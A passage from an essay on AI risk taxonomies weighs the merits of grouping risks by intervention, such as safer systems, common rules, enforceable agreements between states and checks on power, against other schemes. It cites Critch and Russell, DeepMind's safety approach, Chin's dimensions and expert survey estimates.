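A list could instead group risks by what people can do about them. Critch and Russell give a good reason for this. They point out that a list can cover every possibility and still be useless, such as one that sorts disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month. They think a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions.

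The headings might then be safer AI systems, common rules for all competitors, enforceable promises between states, and checks by ordinary people on those in power. Preventive war would go under enforceable promises, and power concentration that nobody sought would go under checks on power. The firm that cuts its safety work would go under both safer systems and common rules. Listing it twice does no harm, because either measure might prevent the disaster, and nobody has to decide first whether competition was the real cause.

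The pharmaceutical industry shows why this can be practical. Drug companies compete hard and gain a lot by being first, yet *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that they rarely race to the bottom on safety. Regulators must approve each drug, companies face huge liability if they cut corners, and doctors and patients prefer medicines with a proven record. Similar rules for AI would reduce the pressure on the firm whether its system was misaligned or merely prone to mistakes, so a government could adopt them without knowing the result of the residual-risk test.

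*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* separates misuse from misalignment because stopping a hostile person requires different defences from stopping a hostile AI. It also notes that technical work can help with structural risks, because regulators can demand more of AI systems if developers can align them with whatever target the rules set.

Chin describes each risk along seven dimensions, including whether the harm is intentional, how many agents it involves and whether it falls on outsiders, and suggests measures for each. This approach suits risks with several causes, but the measures don't always fit. For example, those for intentional harm include checking customers' identities and strengthening cybersecurity, neither of which would stop a government from bombing a data centre.

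When the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues assumed that people would take pragmatic measures against each risk, they no longer gave competitive dynamics more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, but they still gave power centralization more than that. If they are right, ordinary measures could reduce the danger from races but would leave a larger danger from concentrated power.

This approach also has disadvantages. The possible interventions depend on who is using the list. Google DeepMind leaves structural risks out of its technical plan partly because an AI developer can do less about them, which is reasonable for a company, but a government that copied the plan would leave out the risks that most need government action. A list of remedies may also omit dangers that nobody has found a way to address, so it should have a heading for unsolved problems.

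Grouping risks by intervention doesn't eliminate double counting either, since safer systems and common rules may prevent the same disaster. That matters less to someone deciding what to fund next, who only needs to know how much each measure would add to those already in place. But a government that pays for safer AI also needs to know whether it will still need enforceable agreements between states. To decide that, it needs an estimate of the risk that would remain with safer AI, which the categories don't provide.
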